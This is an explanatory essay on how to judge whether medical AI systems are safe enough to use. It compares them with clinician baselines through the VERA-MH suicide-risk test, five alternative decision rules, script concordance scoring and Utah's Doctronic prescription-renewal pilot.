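*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. A language model plays a user based on one of 100 invented personas and talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. A second model then grades whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the proper limits of an AI system. The team tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, but no clinicians.

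Clinicians did check the grading of an earlier version. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations, and three of them graded each one. After correction for chance, their agreement with one another was 0.77, and a model grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The grader can therefore apply this rubric about as consistently as these clinicians. All six worked for Spring Health, the company whose staff developed the test, and had trained together on the rubric, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

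The published scores don't show how clinicians would do in the chatbot's place. In 53% of the clinicians' ratings, the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. That may be terrible, but doctors could do better or worse. If family doctors answering the same messages by text failed to establish this 10% of the time, the chatbots would be far more dangerous than the doctors. If the doctors failed 60% of the time, the chatbots would be slightly better on this point.

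The missing comparison with humans matters more because one serious fault is enough to give a conversation the rubric's worst rating on a given point. In 63 of the clinicians' 229 disagreements, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as having high potential for harm. A careful counsellor's conversations would probably sometimes get the worst rating from a colleague.

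The model graders also missed some of the worst behaviour. They identified 77% to 85%, depending on the model, of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed in the most harmful category. If they spotted faults more reliably in a chatbot's writing than in a counsellor's, or the reverse, they would bias a comparison between the two, so clinicians would need to check the grading of human conversations separately.

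A human baseline for this test looks feasible. The users are simulated, so nobody in distress would be at risk, and counsellors who already work by text could talk to the same personas. The rubric would need to change, because a counsellor can't be expected to remind the user of the limits of AI, and guiding someone to human help means something different when a human is already answering. The fairest comparison would probably use the other three points: noticing the risk, asking about it and being supportive.

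A lower baseline would be even easier to add. Belli and colleagues could run the test on a program that answers every message with a crisis line number, much as Wu and colleagues scored an adviser that does nothing. The program would fail to ask about suicidal thoughts whenever it should. But its results on the other points would show how much of a chatbot's score a fixed reply could earn, and how much depends on responding to the particular person.

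## What rule should turn the comparison into a safety judgement?

Even with a complete distribution of clinician performance, judging whether a model is safe enough to use requires a decision rule. Reasonable rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results.

### Five rules for one model

Suppose that, of 100 clinicians, 60 make severe errors in 5% of cases, 30 in 10% and 10 in 20%, for a mean of 8%. A model makes severe errors in 9% of the same cases. In one case in 200, it invents a test result and recommends treatment for it, a kind of error no clinician made. All these rates are exact, so the differences between them are not due to chance.

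| Rule | Assumed threshold | The model's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the mean, within a non-inferiority margin | 8% plus 2 points | 9% | Pass |
| Above a chosen percentile rank | Safer than half of clinicians | Safer than 40 of 100 | Fail |
| Above the lowest performance that licensing would tolerate | 15% | 9% | Pass |
| No new kind of severe error | None | One case in 200 | Fail |
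| A fixed ceiling, whatever clinicians do | 1% | 9% | Fail |

A non-inferiority margin is the largest acceptable shortfall against the human comparison, fixed in advance. Fixing thresholds in advance matters for every rule in the table, because a developer who chose them after seeing the results could require the model to be safer than only a quarter of clinicians and set the ceiling at 10%, which would turn two of the failures into passes.

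### The value judgement in each rule

Using the mean assumes that only the total number of severe errors matters, not who suffers them. The margin then sets how many more severe errors are acceptable in exchange for other benefits. Over 100,000 cases, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 2,000 more severe errors, so patients should get something substantial in return, such as an answer today instead of in three weeks.

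A real study also has to show that the shortfall is within the margin, which usually means that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must fall below the margin. If the measured difference were 1 point, meeting a 2-point margin would take about 6,000 unrelated cases on each side of the comparison. With 300 on each side, the interval would extend to about 5.5 points. Researchers with a small study will therefore be tempted to choose a generous margin, and readers should ask how they justified it.

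A rule based on percentile rank protects the patients of ordinary clinicians, most of whom would face a higher risk with this model. But the rank doesn't measure how much better or worse the model is than each clinician. If the error rate of the ten weakest clinicians rose from 20% to 50%, the mean for all clinicians would rise to 11%. Replacing all the clinicians with the model would then prevent errors instead of adding them, but the model's rank would still be 40%.

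The argument for the licensing rule is consistency. If the authorities let a doctor practise with an error rate of 15%, it seems arbitrary to ban a model with a rate of 9%. In practice, it is hard to know what error rate the authorities allow, because licensing boards examine knowledge and investigate complaints but don't normally measure how often each doctor makes severe errors. A model could also repeat its mistakes with millions of patients, far more than a doctor near the minimum standard would see.

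Rejecting any model that makes a new kind of severe error makes sense if existing safeguards work best against familiar mistakes. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose, but is less likely to notice that the test result behind a prescription never existed. In the heart-risk study, this rule would have rejected all six models that made errors of two levels, because no clinician made one. But, applied strictly, the rule would also reject a model that prevented 50 familiar errors for every new one it introduced. The outcome also depends on how finely we classify errors, since an invented test result could count as a new kind of error or as another case of "wrong treatment".

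A fixed ceiling treats safety as something patients are entitled to, however their doctors perform. In the example, every clinician fails it too.

Some fixed yardsticks express a value judgement as a number. On the *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, the company Cortico's test of whether models recognise dangerous conditions, a model loses 7 points for completely missing a serious case and 1 point for needlessly escalating a harmless one. If p is the chance that a case is serious, the expected penalty is 7p for not escalating and 1 − p for escalating, so escalation is better once p exceeds 1 in 8. (This ignores the smaller penalty for escalating with the wrong reason.) Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 73.5, but the test couldn't distinguish it from four other models. A model that escalated everyone and always named the right danger would score 42.7. This yardstick needs no clinicians, but a doctor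 who thinks a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a wasted visit would want a different ranking.

### Giving credit for minority answers

All five rules assume that we can tell when an answer is wrong. Where experts disagree, evaluators can use the whole distribution of expert answers as the reference standard. Medical schools have done this for years with script concordance tests, which measure how people revise a judgement after receiving new information. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write and score them.

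A question about the man of 70 with the headache and the aching jaw might read: "If you were thinking of an inflamed artery, and then you found that his blood test for inflammation was normal, this diagnosis would become..." The test taker picks a number from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely), where 0 means the finding makes no difference. A panel of fifteen experienced clinicians has answered the same question individually. An answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

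| Answer | Panel members (invented) | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| −1 | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

The final score is the average credit across all questions, as a percentage. A perfect score requires always choosing the panel's most popular answer, which few experts do. In this example, an expert as likely as the panel to pick each answer would earn an average credit of (9/15 × 1) + (4/15 × 0.44) + (2/15 × 0.22), or about 0.75. A model's score of 75% therefore doesn't mean it was wrong a quarter of the time.

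In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attendings.

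The models that reason at length before answering chose −2 and +2 too often and didn't recognise when new information should change nothing. This matters for safety because a doctor who treats a normal blood test as ruling out an inflamed artery may withhold steroids. All these models are now old. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) has since included the public questions in a collection of 30 medical tests run on 61 models, but its headline rankings combine many tests.

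Script concordance scores also have a weakness. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated the score someone would get on three real tests by answering 0 to every question.

| Test | Residents' average | Always answering 0 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 71.2 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 70.3 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
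| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

Someone who ignored every new finding, always choosing 0, would score about 52, close to Gemini's result, though Gemini answered different questions. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real test takers did this. But a developer could easily train a model to choose 0 more often, which might raise its score without improving its judgement.

This method has two other limitations for judging safety. As with a majority vote, the most popular answer earns full credit even if most of the panel is wrong. An answer that nobody on the panel chose earns nothing, even if it is defensible. If 10% of clinicians hold a view, a panel of 15 has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of including none of them. It would be sensible to have a physician review zero-credit answers and decide whether they are dangerous or merely unusual.

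The format is also narrow. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls it a constrained proxy, because a score for revising beliefs on a five-point scale can't be converted into a score for handling uncertainty in written advice.

### Is human level safe enough?

Some people would reject a model that performs exactly as well as doctors, partly because doctors already make many mistakes. For example, if most doctors would give needless antibiotics to a man with a positive urine culture, a model that matches them will make the habit harder to break.

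A better reason is that safer models may be available, since the models in NOHARM differed greatly in their rates of potential severe harm. Suppose doctors had a rate of 15% on the same cases. A model with a rate of 12% would do better than them, but offering it to patients would be hard to defend if another model at a similar price had a rate of 3%.

Equal error rates also don't guarantee patients equal legal recourse after an error. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient harmed by a doctor could normally sue for far more. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause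 and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

The reply is that demanding perfection from AI preserves the harm patients suffer now. Suppose developers cut the invented model's severe error rate to 4%, which is half the clinicians' mean but still above the 1% ceiling. If the model would otherwise have handled 100,000 randomly chosen cases a year, enforcing the ceiling would mean about 4,000 more severe errors annually. For patients with no doctor, the alternative may be no advice at all, which did worse than every model in NOHARM when Wu and colleagues counted cases.

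Utah's memorandum contains a version of this reply. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The office answered that many human renewals don't meet that standard. Covering doctors approve queues of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing history alone. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video or phone appointment, and that it record the reasons of any who decline.

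The memorandum acknowledges weaknesses in its comparison: an emergency doctor can examine the patient, a local pharmacist may know them, and past records matter most in long-term illness. It also cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. That figure covers far more than expired prescriptions, so it is a poor guide to how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. Most importantly, showing that doctors often work with incomplete records doesn't show how often they make mistakes, and the office gives no error rate for human renewals.

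Both sides could accept a rule that a model must be safer than the care its patients would otherwise get, with no clearly safer model available at a similar cost. This standard would rise as models improved, so approvals should expire. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

### What regulators measure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often recommends multi-reader, multi-case studies for imaging devices, and these studies measure clinicians' errors directly. When the device is software that assists radiologists, the baseline is their unaided performance. The studies usually compare averages across readers, so software could pass while making some readers perform worse. A regulator can check for this because the data include each reader's results. This design tests how well software assists radiologists, so software that replaces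 them needs to be compared directly with unaided readers.

Utah's prescribing pilots rely on physicians to check the AI's decisions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of review for Doctronic. A physician first approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, then reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally checks only a random sample. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the initial review at 250 renewals for each class of drug and the later sample at about 10%.

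If physicians found no severe errors in 250 renewals, the true rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. In a newer pilot, Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne, and physicians approve them in advance for only the first 100 patients (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If they found no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Acne treatments are less dangerous than many heart drugs, so a smaller sample may be reasonable.

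The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, requires Doctronic's monthly reports to include how often physicians agree with the AI. Agreement is a poor substitute for the error rates of both the physicians and the AI. If physicians make the wrong decision on 5% of renewals, an AI that copied all their mistakes would agree with them 100% of the time, while one that made no mistakes would agree only 95% of the time.

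The company's evidence has the same weakness. Its proposal cites a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 online urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its main diagnosis matched in 81%. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them. That review is more informative than the agreement rate because it allows for the clinician being wrong.

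Utah investigates disagreements and scores them for risk, but this can't reveal mistakes that the AI and the physician share. The state could fix this at little expense by adding renewals that physicians had decided on their own to those under review, without telling the reviewers which were which. That would produce separate error rates for the AI and for physicians. Having two physicians review some of the same renewals would also show how much physicians disagree.

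In practice, Utah seems to rely more on limiting the damage an error can do than on measuring how often errors happen. Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, but not for controlled substances, injections or drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before every renewal. These precautions make sense whatever the human error rate turns out to be.

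In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The department refused the next day, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason to think patients were safe at that stage, but only indirect evidence about a later phase in which most renewals go out unchecked.

### From test cases to patients

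A model can pass any of these rules on written cases and still do badly with patients. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used older language models to work out what was wrong and where to seek care. The paper broke the loss of accuracy into steps.

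| What the researchers measured | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| The model's answer to a complete description written by doctors | 95% |
| The model's answer to one message written by a user | 83% |
| The model's answer after a back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
| The participant's own answer after using the model | 34% |

About half of the 61-point drop came from how people described the problem and how the conversation went, which better test cases could capture. The other 30 points came from the step between the model's answer and the person's conclusion, which testing the model alone cannot measure. People with a model did no better than people without one. Raman and colleagues caution that this breakdown may not apply elsewhere.

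A model's rank among clinicians on written cases carries over to real patients only if clinicians lose as much accuracy as the model does. Clinicians seem likely to lose less, because they can notice a puzzled face, ask again and check that the patient has understood. Suppose a model gets 90% of written cases right and a doctor gets 80%. If the model loses 40 points with real patients and the doctor loses 15, the doctor ends up ahead, at 65% against 50%. The trial didn't include a group who consulted doctors, so we can't use it to work out how much accuracy doctors lose.

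Language models can fail to help professional users too. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers reconsidered their decisions after getting advice from a language model, and rated the notes they wrote with its help more highly. But they got no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them, so their favourable ratings were a poor guide to whether care had improved.

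Clinical work involves more than writing a good plan, even without a patient in the conversation. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes PhysicianBench, which adapts 100 tasks from the same kind of electronic consultation as NOHARM. The model has to find the facts in a simulated record system, place the orders and document them, which takes 27 steps on average. GPT-5.5 came first on the HealthRex leaderboard, but it completed only 46.3% of tasks on a typical attempt and 28% on all three attempts. A hospital that wants an AI to carry out its own advice needs to know the second figure, because staff have to check every attempt if the AI succeeds only on some of them.

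For a chatbot that patients use directly, the most convincing test would randomly assign them to the chatbot or to their usual care and count the harmful decisions in each group. Any of the five rules could then apply to what patients did. Such a trial would need thousands of people, because severe errors are rare, but a service with millions of users could recruit that many quickly.
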